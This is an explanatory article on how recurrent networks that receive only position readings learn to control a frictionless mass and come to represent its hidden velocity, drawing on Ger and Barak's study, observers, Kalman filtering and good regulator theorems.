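# How recurrent networks that see only part of a system's state come to represent hidden variables such as velocity

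## Control with part of the state missing: the background

A mass slides without friction along a straight line, and a controller has to bring it to rest at position zero. At each time step, the controller pushes the mass left or right and receives a measurement of its position, but not its velocity. Such control problems are common because many sensors measure only position. A single camera frame, for example, shows where a ball is but not where it is heading.

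A recurrent neural network is one kind of controller that can cope with the missing information. Its units pass their activity back to one another from each time step to the next. Neuroscientists use these networks to model brain circuits, and engineers use them to process signals that unfold in time. When a network is trained on a task like the one above, its activity can come to vary with the velocity of the mass, although velocity was never among its inputs. Ger and Barak (2025) point out in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* that the conditions under which this happens are poorly understood, particularly when a network's outputs influence its later inputs. They chose the mass on a line as their main case because it is simple enough for a largely exact analysis.

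### State, observation and what lies between them

The *state* of a system is the set of variables that, together with any forces that act from now on, determines how the system will move. For the mass, these variables are position and velocity. Two masses with the same position and velocity will move identically under the same forces, whatever they did before. DSPRelated's *State Space Models*, a page from an online text on signal processing, describes the present state as a summary of all past inputs, so it has to contain all of the system's memory. *State variables* quotes a similar requirement from Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning to act. There, the state must include every aspect of past interaction that makes a difference for the future.

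An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the controller, and a *hidden variable* is a variable of the environment that never reaches it. A controller with *partial-state feedback* receives only some of the variables that determine how the system will move. Here it receives position but not velocity, whereas with *full-state feedback* it receives both.

The full-state problem has a well-known solution. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out for systems with linear equations and a quadratic cost (both explained below): over a long horizon, the best control signal is a fixed linear function of the present state. For the mass this means

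push = −k1 × position − k2 × velocity,

with two constants, the gains k1 and k2. The past does not enter the formula, so a controller with full-state feedback can do without memory. Under partial-state feedback the second term has nothing to multiply.

In Ger and Barak's task, the controller receives exact position readings but no velocity readings. If the position readings were also noisy, the controller could at best infer a probability distribution over the current state, called a belief.

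### The double integrator

Control theorists call the mass on a line a *double integrator*. Write p for position, v for velocity, u for the push and y for the observation. The mass has weight one, so the push equals the acceleration, and one time step takes the system from t to t+1 as follows:

p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t)

v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t)

y(t) = p(t)

The system is called a double integrator because pushes add up to a velocity and velocities add up to a position. In matrix form, the state x = (p, v), made up of position and velocity, obeys x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) with y(t) = C x(t), where u is the push, y is the observation, A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), B is the column (0, 1) and C is the row (1, 0). The state is only partially observed because the zero in C leaves velocity out of y.

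Suppose the mass starts at position 1 with velocity 0, and the controller pushes with u = −1. The next position is 1 + 0 = 1, and the next velocity is 0 − 1 = −1. The mass is now moving towards zero, but the observation is still 1, because a push changes the velocity after one step and the position only after two. If the controller then pushes with u = +1, the position becomes 1 − 1 = 0 and the velocity −1 + 1 = 0, so the mass is at rest at the target after two steps. The observations were 1, 1 and 0, so the controller received the same number at the first two steps, although the correct pushes were opposite.

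Without the second push, the mass still reaches position 0 at step two, but with velocity −1, so one step later it is at −1 and moving away. The reading at step two is 0 in both runs, although the mass has stopped in one and is still moving in the other.

### The recurrent network

Ger and Barak's controller is a network of N = 100 units. Its *network state*, written h, is the vector of the activities of these units. (Much of the literature calls h the "hidden state", which invites confusion with hidden variables of the environment.) At each step the network receives the new position and computes

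h(t+1) = φ(W h(t) + m y(t+1))

u(t+1) = zᵀ h(t+1)

The input weights m, one per unit, spread the single position reading over the hundred units. The output weights z combine the activities of all the units into one weighted sum, zᵀh, which is the push. The recurrent weights W are a 100 by 100 table of numbers that set how strongly each unit's activity at one step drives every unit at the next. The function φ acts on each unit separately. In the simulations it is the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps activities between −1 and 1 and leaves small values almost unchanged. For the mathematical analysis, Ger and Barak dropped φ, which makes the network linear.

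Only W gives the network a memory. If every entry of W is zero, h(t+1) depends on y(t+1) and on nothing else, and the push is a function of the present position. With φ dropped and a network that starts from zero activity, substituting the update into itself shows what W adds:

u(t) = (zᵀm) y(t) + (zᵀWm) y(t−1) + (zᵀW²m) y(t−2) + …

Each earlier reading contributes to the present push, with a weight that gains one factor of W at each step. Information about past pushes can persist in the same way, even though the network has no separate input for them, because each push is a weighted sum of the activities in h and W carries those activities forward.

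### Training by acting and training by imitation

The network pushes the mass, the mass moves, and the network receives the new position, updates its state, and pushes again. In *closed-loop training*, the network learns inside this loop, so its outputs change the environment and therefore its own next inputs. A bad push increases the loss immediately and also moves the mass to a different position, which affects all later pushes.

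In *open-loop training*, the network learns a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, and its outputs don't affect its later inputs. Ger and Barak used a teacher network that had already learned to control the mass. They fed it random, uncorrelated numbers in place of positions and recorded the pushes it produced. They then trained a second network, the student, on the same numbers to minimize the average squared difference between its pushes and the teacher's. In another example, Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025) trained a linear recurrent network on a noise signal until its output matched that of a target filter, a fixed rule that computes an output signal by weighting past values of the input.

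The closed-loop cost is quadratic, meaning it is built from squares. Ger and Barak took the squared distance of the state from the target, p² + v², at every step and averaged it over the episode. A further term, β times the sum of the squared pushes, can penalize strong pushes, but they set β to zero in their main experiments. In the worked example, the two pushes take the mass through the states (1, −1) and (0, 0), where the squared distances are 2 and 0, so the average over 50 steps is 0.04. If a controller leaves the mass at rest at position 1, the cost is 1 at every step. Recht gives two reasons why quadratic costs are popular. They are convex (in a linear system, this means the search for the best pushes has a single valley to descend), and random disturbances of the system add a constant to them without changing which pushes are best.

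Ger and Barak train the network in episodes of 50 steps, each starting from a position and a velocity drawn at random between −2 and 2. After an episode, the training program works backwards through the steps with the chain rule to find how a slight change in each weight in W, m and z would have altered the cost. An early push affects all later positions, and through them all later network states, so the calculation has to include the equations of the mass as well as those of the network. The program then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average cost over 100 episodes, and repeats the process.

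Ger and Barak describe this as training with policy gradients. In reinforcement learning, that phrase usually refers to a weaker method, in which the learner tries random variations of its actions and estimates the gradient from the rewards that follow. Recht argues that such sampling methods are necessarily less effective than methods that compute actual gradients. In his test on the double integrator, where the controller had full-state feedback and only two gains to find, a sampled policy gradient needed thousands of times as many samples as a method that first fits the equations of motion to data. Ger and Barak list their direct gradient computations among the limitations of their study. Their networks do not receive velocity as input, but the cost function includes it and the gradient is computed using the equations of motion, which makes conditions favourable for learning about a hidden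 variable.

### Growth, decay and the spectral radius

Whether a controller succeeds depends first on whether the motion dies out or grows. In a linear system, the eigenvalues of the matrix that updates the state determine this. The matrix changes the direction of most vectors, but it only stretches or shrinks an eigenvector, by a factor called the eigenvalue. After t steps, the component of the state along that eigenvector has been multiplied by the eigenvalue t times.

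In the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, each number is the sum of the two before it. Its state is the latest pair of numbers, and the matrix that produces the next pair has the eigenvalues 1.618 and −0.618. The component with eigenvalue 1.618 soon dominates, and the sequence then grows by about 62 per cent at every step. *The z Transform*, a chapter from a textbook on digital control, gives a rule that produces a shrinking sequence, in which each new value is 0.9 times the last value minus 0.2 times the one before. Starting from 1 and 1, this gives 0.7, 0.43 and about 0.25. The eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.4, so both components shrink by at least half at each step.

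The *spectral radius* of a matrix is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. A discrete-time linear system settles to zero from any start if the spectral radius of its matrix is below 1, and diverges from almost any start if it is even slightly above 1. Recht gives the example of three machines in a data centre that heat themselves and one another. Without cooling, the largest eigenvalue is about 1.024, so the corresponding pattern of temperatures grows about elevenfold in a hundred steps.

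Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, which describe oscillation. The absolute value of a pair determines how fast the oscillation grows or decays, and its angle in the complex plane determines how far the oscillation advances per step. A mass that oscillates around zero with growing swings has a pair with absolute value above 1.

Without any pushes, the double integrator lies on the border of stability, since both of its eigenvalues equal 1. A theorem in Gajic's (2003) lecture slides on linear systems counts a system on the border as marginally stable only if its eigenvalues are distinct. Here they are equal, and a mass that starts with some velocity drifts away forever, by the same distance at each step. Control has to move both eigenvalues inside the border. The two pushes in the worked example follow the rule u = −p − 2v, which turns the system's matrix into one with the rows (1,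 1) and (−1, −1). Both eigenvalues of that matrix are 0, as far inside the border as possible. Its square is the zero matrix, so the rule brings the mass to rest at zero within two steps from any position and velocity.

The spectral radius of W also describes the network's memory. Ger and Barak drew the initial entries of W at random with a standard deviation of 0.01, which gives a matrix of this size a spectral radius of roughly 0.1. The trace of an old position reading therefore fades about tenfold with every step, so an untrained network has hardly any memory. Once the loop is closed, the network and the mass form one *coupled system* with a joint state of 102 numbers (position, velocity and a hundred activities). This system has its own eigenvalues, so the spectral radius of W alone does not determine whether the mass settles.

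The rule u = −p − 2v includes velocity, so a network with partial-state feedback cannot compute it from its current input alone. This leaves three questions. First, why is velocity needed at all? The network receives an exact position at every step, and it is not obvious that every rule from position to push must fail. Second, what would show that a network represents velocity, when its state is a list of a hundred unlabelled activities? Third, how can we track how this representation develops during training, when the weights, the network state and the motion of the mass are all changing together? In Ger and Barak's closed-loop experiments, the training loss falls quickly and then stalls for a time before the mass comes under control, so there is at least a definite stretch of training to examine.

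## Why position alone is not enough, and how memory supplies velocity

### Rules that use only the current position

Without recurrent weights, the linear network has no memory and its push is u = g·y, where g is the overlap zᵀm of the output and input weights. The matrix that updates position and velocity then has the rows (1, 1) and (g, 1). A number λ is an eigenvalue of this matrix if (1 − λ)² = g, so the two eigenvalues are

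λ = 1 ± √g

Ger and Barak derive this formula for a network whose recurrent weights are still negligible, as they are early in training. No choice of g brings both eigenvalues below 1 in absolute value, so the mass never settles.

If g is positive, one eigenvalue exceeds 1. The controller pushes the mass away from zero, with more force the farther out it is, and the mass diverges. With g = 0.04, the eigenvalues are 1.2 and 0.8. The component with eigenvalue 1.2 grows by 20 per cent per step, so it becomes about 9,000 times as large in 50 steps. If g is zero, the controller never pushes and the mass drifts.

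A negative g also fails to settle the mass, even though the pushes then point towards the target. √g is now imaginary, and both eigenvalues have the absolute value √(1 + |g|), which is again above 1. With g = −0.04, this is √1.04, or about 1.020. The mass swings around zero about once every 32 steps, and the swings grow by a factor of about 2.7 over an episode of 50 steps. Weaker pushes slow this growth, but the swings still grow for any negative g.

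Such a rule acts like a spring. As long as the mass is to the right of zero, the controller pushes it left, even when it is already moving left quickly, so the mass reaches zero too fast and overshoots. In continuous time, a mass on a frictionless spring keeps swinging with constant amplitude. In discrete time, the swings grow, because a push based on the reading at one step does not change the position until two steps later.

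A curved rule u = f(y) has the same problem. The value f(0) must be zero, or the controller would push a resting mass off the target, but then a mass passing through the target receives no push there, whatever its speed. Near the target, the slope of f replaces g, so small deviations grow whenever that slope is not zero. If the slope is zero, the pushes near the target are too weak for a linear analysis to show whether deviations grow, and to a first approximation the mass drifts. A network of tanh units without recurrent weights computes such a rule, with slope zᵀm at the target, so adding units does not help.

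### Which gains on position and velocity work

Suppose now that the controller receives the velocity as well and applies u = −k1 × position − k2 × velocity. The update matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (−k1, 1 − k2), and its eigenvalues are the roots of

λ² − (2 − k2)λ + (1 − k2 + k1) = 0

Ger and Barak use this equation to divide the plane of gains (k1, k2) into three regimes: stable motion, growing oscillation, and growth along a real eigenvalue. The exact boundaries take only a few lines to work out. Call the roots λ1 and λ2. Three combinations of them can be read off the equation:

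(1 − λ1)(1 − λ2) = k1

(1 + λ1)(1 + λ2) = 4 − 2·k2 + k1

λ1·λ2 = 1 − k2 + k1

If both roots have absolute values below 1, the first two products are positive and the third is below 1. The converse also holds. For a complex pair, λ1·λ2 is the squared absolute value, so requiring it to be below 1 is enough. For two real roots, a positive first product means that both lie below 1 or both above it, and a positive second product means that both lie above −1 or both below it. Two roots above 1, or two below −1, would have a product greater than 1, which leaves only the range between −1 and 1. The mass therefore settles from every start exactly when

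k1 > 0, k2 > k1 and k1 > 2·k2 − 4.

These inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 4). Each side corresponds to a different failure. Beyond the side k1 = 0, the controller no longer pulls the mass back, and the mass runs away in one direction. Beyond the side k1 = k2, the mass oscillates with growing swings. Beyond the third side, the controller overcorrects so strongly that an eigenvalue falls below −1, and the mass ends up switching sides of zero at every step, farther out each time.

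A rule that uses only position has k2 = 0. The first two inequalities then require k1 to be both positive and negative, so no such rule works. The product λ1·λ2 = 1 + k1 − k2 also shows why, since the position gain k1 increases it and the velocity gain k2 reduces it. Velocity feedback therefore has to outweigh the destabilizing effect of position feedback.

The rule u = −p − 2v from the worked example has gains (1, 2), which lie inside the triangle. It is also the fastest linear rule. Kalman, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, calls a system "completely controllable" if suitable pushes can bring it from any state to zero in a finite time. He proves that for such a system with n state variables, updated in discrete steps, a linear feedback rule can do this in at most n steps. The mass has two state variables, and u = −p − 2v, which engineers call a *dead-beat* rule, brings it to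 zero in at most two steps.

### Recovering the velocity from readings and pushes

When the controller cannot measure the state, Kalman lets the control law depend on all present and past readings instead. These readings contain enough information if the system is *observable*, meaning that a finite record of them, together with the control signals over the same period, determines the system's state.

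Linear systems have a simple test for observability. Without any pushes, the current reading is C x, and the readings at the following steps are C A x, C A² x, and so on. Chen's lecture notes *Observer and Observer State Feedback* stack the rows C, CA, ..., CAⁿ⁻¹ into one matrix. The system is observable if this matrix has rank n, meaning that the readings supply n independent equations for the n state variables. For the mass, the rows C = (1, 0) and CA = (1, 1) are independent, so two position readings determine both position and velocity.

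Whether the controller can recover the hidden variable depends on the sensor. With a position sensor, it can recover velocity by combining readings, although no single reading contains it. If the sensor measured velocity instead, C and CA would both be (0, 1), so every further reading would repeat the same equation. The controller could add up velocities to find how far the mass had travelled, but it could never work out where the mass is, because the starting point would remain unknown.

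The recovery formula follows from the equations of motion. The change in position from step t−1 to step t equals the velocity at step t−1. The push at step t−1 then changed that velocity, so

v(t) = y(t) − y(t−1) + u(t−1)

The formula is exact, and it requires both the previous position and the previous action. In the worked example, the controller read a position of 1 at each of the first two steps and pushed with −1 in between. The formula gives the correct velocity at the second step, 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Without the previous action, the estimate would be 0, and the controller would treat a moving mass as stationary.

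### A slow controller with one remembered reading

An approximate velocity can be enough. Consider the following rule, called controller (a) from here on:

u(t) = −0.04 y(t) + 0.03 y(t−1)

Its weight on the current reading is the same −0.04 that produced growing swings above, and the only addition is a term for the previous reading. Rearranging it shows what the extra term does:

u(t) = −0.01 y(t) − 0.03 [y(t) − y(t−1)]

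The bracketed expression is the velocity one step ago. It is a rough estimate of the present velocity because it leaves out the last push. The controller in effect applies a gain of k1 = 0.01 to position and k2 = 0.03 to this estimate.

A network needs only two linear units for this. The first unit copies the current reading, the second copies the previous activity of the first, and the output weights are −0.04 and 0.03. The coupled system of mass and controller has three variables that matter (position, velocity and the remembered reading), and its eigenvalues solve

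λ³ − 2λ² + 1.04λ − 0.03 = 0

One root is about 0.031. The other two form a complex pair with an absolute value of about 0.990, which is the spectral radius of the coupled system. The mass still swings, but over 50 steps the swings shrink to about 60 per cent of their size instead of growing 2.7-fold. If the controller received the true velocity and used the same gains, the spectral radius would also be 0.990 to three decimals, because all the pushes are small and the missing one hardly matters.

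A controller that remembers the last reading but ignores its last action can stabilize the mass, but only with weak gains. Applying the dead-beat gains (1, 2) to the late velocity estimate gives a spectral radius of about 1.77, so the mass diverges quickly under gains that would stop it in two steps if the velocity were exact. The standard root test for cubic equations shows that this type of controller is stable only in a region much smaller than the triangle, with k2 between 0 and 1 and k1 between 0 and k2(1 − k2). The position gain must therefore stay below 0.25, whereas with the true velocity it can approach 4.

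### A fast controller with an exact velocity estimate

For the dead-beat rule, the controller needs the exact formula. Substituting it for the velocity in u = −y − 2v gives

u(t) = −3y(t) + 2[y(t−1) − u(t−1)]

The past enters only through the difference between the last reading and the last push, so the controller has to remember a single number. Let s(t) be a quarter of this difference. (The factor of a quarter only makes the coefficients tidy.) The push becomes

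u(t) = −3y(t) + 8s(t)

and the memory for the next step is a quarter of y(t) − u(t), which works out as

s(t+1) = y(t) − 2s(t)

This is controller (b), with s starting at 0. The push no longer appears in the equation for the memory because it is a fixed combination of y and s.

The following table shows a run from position 1 at rest.

| Step | Position (reading) | Velocity | Memory s | y − 4s | Push |
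|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | 1 | −3 | 5 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After three steps the mass is at rest at the target. From the second row on, the velocity equals y − 4s. This holds for every start, and the proof takes one line. Inserting the update rules for y and s gives

y(t+1) − 4s(t+1) = y(t) + v(t) − 4y(t) + 8s(t) = v(t) + [−3y(t) + 8s(t)] = v(t) + u(t) = v(t+1)

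Nothing in this calculation depends on the values of position, velocity or memory at step t. After a single step, y − 4s is therefore the exact velocity, and it remains so. The push can then be rewritten as

−3y + 8s = −y − 2(y − 4s) = −y − 2 × velocity

Controller (b) is the full-state rule in disguise, although it never receives the velocity, and neither y nor s alone equals the velocity.

Only the first push can be wrong. With s = 0, the expression y − 4s equals the position, so the controller starts as if the velocity equaled the position. In the run above, it therefore applies a push of −3 instead of the correct −1. The average cost over 50 steps is 0.36, compared with 0.04 for a controller that measures the velocity from the start.

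A linear network can also run controller (b) with two units. One copies the reading, and the other holds s, with a recurrent weight of −2 onto itself and a weight of 1 from the first unit. The network's matrix W has eigenvalues 0 and −2, so without the mass in the loop its activity would double in size at every step. In the coupled system, all the eigenvalues that matter are 0. This network controls the mass faster than controller (a), whose W has a spectral radius of 0, so the spectral radius of W alone does not determine whether the coupled system is stable. With tanh units the network can only approximate (b), and it must keep its activities small by using weak input weights and strong output weights.

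### Observers

Control theorists have a general construction for estimating variables that a controller cannot measure. An *observer* is a dynamical system that reconstructs them from the measurements and the known control signals. Its basic form, usually named after David Luenberger, maintains an estimate x̂ of the whole state and updates it at each step:

x̂(t+1) = A x̂(t) + B u(t) + L [y(t) − C x̂(t)]

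The first two terms predict the next state from the equations of motion. The bracketed term is the difference between the actual reading and the reading the estimate implies. The column of gains L determines how strongly this difference corrects each part of the estimate.

Subtracting the observer's equation from that of the system gives the equation for the error e = x − x̂:

e(t+1) = (A − LC) e(t)

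The pushes cancel, so the error shrinks at the same rate whatever the controller does. Without the correction (L = 0), the error evolves according to A alone. For the mass, an error in the initial velocity then never fades, and the position error grows by the same amount at each step. Chen remarks that such uncorrected observers do not work in practice.

*An Introduction to Observers* (Luenberger, 1971) states the central theorem that a designer can give A − LC any desired eigenvalues (complex ones in conjugate pairs) if and only if the system is observable. For the mass, with L = (l1, l2), the eigenvalues are the roots of λ² − (2 − l1)λ + (1 − l1 + l2) = 0. This is the equation for the feedback gains with l2 in place of k1 and l1 in place of k2. The estimate therefore converges when (l2, l1) lies inside the triangle of (k1, k2) values for which control succeeds, and L = (2, 1) removes any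 initial error within two steps. Kalman calls this correspondence between control and estimation the principle of duality.

An observer of the full state does some unnecessary work, because it also estimates the position, which the sensor already supplies. Luenberger shows that for a system with n state variables and m independent measurements, an observer with n − m variables is enough. For the mass n − m is 1, so the single number s in controller (b) is the minimum. In discrete time, a one-variable observer for the velocity can take the form

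v̂(t+1) = v̂(t) + u(t) + ℓ [y(t+1) − y(t) − v̂(t)]

where v̂ is the estimate and ℓ a gain between 0 and 2. The error shrinks by the factor 1 − ℓ at every step. With ℓ = 1 the old estimate drops out, the error disappears after one step, and what remains is the exact recovery formula. Controller (b) contains this observer. Chen arrives at the same kind of design by a different route, predicting the full state first and then correcting it with the newest reading.

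Luenberger shows in a section of his paper that "Almost any System is an Observer". He takes a system without control inputs and feeds its measurements into a second linear system. If the two share no eigenvalues, the state of the second equals a fixed linear transformation of the state of the first, plus a difference. This difference evolves by the second system's own dynamics, so it dies out if that system is stable.

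A single recurrent unit can store enough about past readings to recover velocity when combined with the current reading. Suppose the mass coasts without pushes and the unit's activity h follows h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t) + y(t+1), so that it sums the readings with weights that halve with each step into the past. If the mass is at rest, h settles at twice the position p. If the mass is moving at velocity v, the older readings lag behind, and h soon settles to 2p − 2v. The velocity is then y − h/2, where y is the current reading. Velocity can also be recovered with any other recurrent weight between −1 and 1 except 0, which removes the memory.

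The example leaves out the forces the controller applies to the mass. When the controller acts, Luenberger's second system must also receive the control signal, correctly weighted, or its state no longer follows that of the first. In a recurrent network, W has to supply this signal and also represent velocity in the network state at a scale the output weights can use.

### Noisy readings and the Kalman filter

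So far the readings have been exact. Suppose instead that each reading contains an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The formula y(t) − y(t−1) + u(t−1) then combines the errors of two readings, so the velocity estimate has an error of about 1.4σ, which does not shrink as more readings arrive. Luenberger warns that, for observers in general, a designer can make the estimate converge as fast as desired, but a very fast observer acts like a differentiator and becomes highly sensitive to noise.

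A designer can trade speed for accuracy by lowering the gain ℓ in the one-variable observer. With ℓ = 0.2, the lasting error caused by the noise falls from 1.4σ to about 0.2σ, but an error in the initial estimate shrinks by only a fifth per step, so it takes about ten steps to fall to a tenth of its size.

A fixed gain is a compromise, because the best gain changes over time. At the start of an episode the controller has little information about the velocity, so new readings should move the estimate a great deal. Later the estimate is better than any single reading, and it should move less. The *Kalman filter*, which Kalman (1960) introduced in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, computes the gain afresh at every step. It has the structure of a Luenberger observer, but alongside the estimate it keeps a matrix Σ, the covariance of the estimation error, which records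 how uncertain the position and velocity estimates are and how their errors are related. In the form that Ger and Barak give, with R for the variance of the measurement noise and Q for the covariance of random disturbances to the motion, the steps are

L(t) = A Σ(t) Cᵀ [C Σ(t) Cᵀ + R]⁻¹

x̂(t+1) = A x̂(t) + B u(t) + L(t) [y(t) − C x̂(t)]

Σ(t+1) = [A − L(t) C] Σ(t) Aᵀ + Q

The bracket in the first line is the variance of the difference between the predicted and actual readings. Part of it comes from uncertainty in the estimate and part from the sensor noise R. If R is large, the gain is small and the estimate changes little. In *New Results in Linear Filtering and Prediction Theory*, Kalman and Bucy derived the corresponding equation for the covariance in continuous time and showed that its solution completely specifies the optimal filter.

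The filter reproduces the earlier results when applied to the mass with exact readings and no disturbances (R and Q both zero). In Ger and Barak's episodes, the initial position and velocity are independent and equally uncertain. The first gain is then L = (1, 0), so the first reading determines the position but not the velocity. At the next step, all the remaining uncertainty about the position comes from the unknown velocity, and the gain becomes (2, 1), the same gain that made the observer converge in two steps. After this second correction, Σ is zero.

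With noisy readings and no disturbances, the filter amounts to fitting a straight line to the positions after subtracting the known effect of the pushes. With no prior knowledge of the velocity, two readings determine it to within 1.4σ and ten readings to within about 0.11σ. When random disturbances also act on the mass, old readings become less useful, and the gain levels off at a value that depends on the ratio of disturbances to sensor noise.

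If the noise and the initial uncertainty are Gaussian, x̂ and Σ together fully describe the belief about the present state. A controller with noisy readings therefore has to track both its velocity estimate and how uncertain that estimate is, because the right correction depends on both. In Ger and Barak's noise-free task, two readings determine the state exactly.

Strongly nonlinear systems need other methods. In *Observer-based neural networks for flow estimation and control* (2025), Déda, Dawson and colleagues keep the layout of the Luenberger observer but replace its matrices with neural networks. One network predicts the next state of a fluid flow, another computes the sensor readings that this state implies, and a third computes a correction from the difference between those readings and the actual ones. In one test, they estimated velocities in the wake of a cylinder from a few pressure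 sensors on the walls and passed the estimates to a controller that stabilized the flow. The neural networks make the method more general, but they leave it without a formal proof that the estimates converge.

### Combining the estimate with the control rule

A controller that uses an estimate in place of the true state applies u = −K x̂, where K is the row of gains (k1, k2). The estimate is wrong at first, the wrong pushes move the mass, and it is not obvious that two components which work separately will also work together. The *separation principle* guarantees that they do. Since x̂ = x − e, the state and the error evolve as

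x(t+1) = (A − BK) x(t) + BK e(t)

e(t+1) = (A − LC) e(t)

The error influences the state without being influenced by it. The combined system therefore has the eigenvalues of A − BK, which the feedback gains determine, and those of A − LC, which the observer gains determine. Luenberger describes the observer as adding its own eigenvalues without changing those of the control design. Texas A&M University's lecture *State Feedback and Observers III* proves the principle for a general class of observers, including those with fewer variables than the state.

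Controller (b) is an example. The rule u = −y − 2v contributes two eigenvalues of 0, and the velocity observer contributes a third. Controller (b) needs three steps, one to obtain the velocity and two to stop the mass.

Separation also holds in a stronger sense for a linear system with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost. The best controller then combines the Kalman filter with the feedback gains that would be best if the state were known, so an engineer can solve estimation and control one after the other. Ger and Barak point out that their network has to solve both together while also learning the equations of motion. Its architecture does not assign estimation and control to separate parts.

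The separation principle assumes that the observer uses the correct equations of motion. If the true mass is larger than the one in the observer's equations, each push changes the true velocity less than it changes the estimate, and the error no longer evolves independently of the state. Based on the eigenvalues of the coupled system, controller (b) succeeds only if the true mass is between 0.8 and 1.25 times the assumed one. The same rule u = −p − 2v with a measured velocity would work for any mass above 0.75. Controller (a), with its weak gains and late estimate, tolerates any mass above about 0.05. The fast controller therefore depends on an accurate model of how pushes change the velocity, while the slow one hardly does. This difference is relevant to whether a successful controller must contain such a model.

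## Whether success requires an internal model of the hidden variable

### What the task requires of the network state

The argument that a successful network must represent velocity has three premises. First, bringing the mass to rest requires pushes that depend on velocity, because no fixed rule that sets the push from the current position alone works. Second, the current reading does not include velocity. Third, the push depends only on the network state, u = zᵀh. If two moments share a position but need different pushes, the network state must differ between them, so h must vary with velocity at a given position.

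The word "fixed" in the first premise matters, because a controller that alternates between two rules can bring the mass to rest from any start in three steps. It applies u = y on the first step, u = −3y on the second and u = y on the third. The first push changes the velocity to v + p, which is also the new position. When velocity and position are equal, the dead-beat push −p − 2v equals −3p, which is the controller's second push. After that push, the velocity is the negative of the position, so the dead-beat push is p, which is the controller's third push. The controller stores no past readings or pushes, only whether the current step is odd or even.

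This controller forces velocity into a known relation with position instead of estimating it. From the second reading on, position and step number together determine velocity, so a weaker form of the argument's conclusion still holds. The network state varies with velocity, but not because it stores past readings. A linear network that starts from zero activity cannot alternate in this way, because it weights past readings by the same rule at every step. A tanh network could approximate the alternation with units that saturate on every other step.

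The argument also requires the starting position and velocity to vary between episodes. If every episode began at position 1 with velocity 0, a network could solve the task without using its readings, by producing the pushes −1, +1 and then zeros. Its state would track the velocity only because both change with time. If the starting velocity were 0.1, the same pushes would leave the mass drifting, and it would end a 50-step episode at about position 5. Ger and Barak rule this solution out by drawing the starting position and velocity at random.

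The premises imply little more than that the network must depend on velocity. It does not need an exact estimate, because controller (a) settles the mass with an estimate that leaves out the last push. It also does not need a unit dedicated to velocity, because controller (b) represents the exact velocity only as the combination y − 4s.

Success does not require a simulator of the mass either. Nobody could use controller (b)'s memory update to predict the effect of a different push, because its weights combine the equations of motion with the control rule.

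Dependence on the previous reading is a weak requirement, since even Ger and Barak's untrained networks retain a faint trace of that reading. To succeed, a network also needs output weights that turn this dependence into suitable gains on position and velocity.

### General theorems about regulators with one goal

Several theorems seem to support a stronger conclusion, that a successful controller contains a model of what it controls. They differ in what they count as a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous". For a recurrent controller, the main distinction is between a model of how the environment changes, which would be in the weights, and an estimate of the environment's current state, which would be in the network's state.

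In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a regulator and a system that together determine an outcome. In one example, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The bird's flight belongs to the system, and whatever happens in the hunter's brain belongs to the regulator. They call a regulator optimal if the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how widely they are spread, is as low as possible.

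Suppose a regulator responds to the same system event sometimes with an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes with one that leads to outcome B. Shifting probability towards the more common of the two outcomes would lower the entropy, so this regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator may still vary its actions, but all the actions it uses for a given event lead to the same outcome. Keeping only one of them leaves the outcome unchanged. The simplest optimal regulator therefore assigns one action to each system event, and Conant and Ashby call this assignment a model.

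Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, but call these unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, conclude that the theorem does not show that every good regulator must be a model of its system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that a regulator may respond to every event with the same action, in which case its actions reflect nothing about the system. Low entropy is also an odd measure of success, because a mass that always comes to rest at position 5 produces outcomes as uniform as one that always comes to rest at zero.

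The proof has a further problem with hidden variables, because it changes the regulator's response to one system event while keeping its responses to all others the same. A controller that senses only position cannot do this when two velocities produce the same readings. The theorem covers a single regulator with a single goal, but it assumes that the regulator can respond to the hidden variable. For a mass with full-state feedback, the theorem implies only that the push is a function of position and velocity, as in u = −p − 2v.

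Virgo and colleagues proved a version of the good regulator theorem that allows partial observation. They treat the controller and its environment as one coupled system and choose a "good set" of joint states, for example those in which the mass lies between −10 and 10. A controller is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty subset that the coupled system never leaves once inside. An observer can then attribute to each controller state a belief, consisting of all the environment states that occur with it in this subset. They show that these beliefs change consistently, in that after each action and reading, the new belief includes every environment state compatible with the old belief, the action and the reading.

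This theorem applies to one network with one fixed goal, and it gives sensible results for the two controllers. In controller (b), after the first step, each network state occurs with exactly one velocity, so the attributed belief is certain. Controller (a) keeps the current and previous readings but not the one before them, which affected the last push, so its network state leaves the velocity uncertain by up to 0.3 in either direction if the readings stay between −10 and 10.

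Virgo and colleagues stress, however, that the model belongs to the observer's interpretation as much as to the system, and that it may be trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which works with only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes. Similarly, a mass attached to a spring in thick oil would come to rest without help, so a controller that did nothing would also count as a good regulator. The general theorem therefore guarantees some belief, but not one that varies with velocity. The claim about velocity also depends on the fact that fixed rules based only on position fail on the double integrator.

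A related result in control theory is the *internal model principle*, which goes back to Francis and Wonham (1976). *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a guide to a class of results, each giving sufficient conditions for a controller to contain an internal model of its environment in certain regulation problems.

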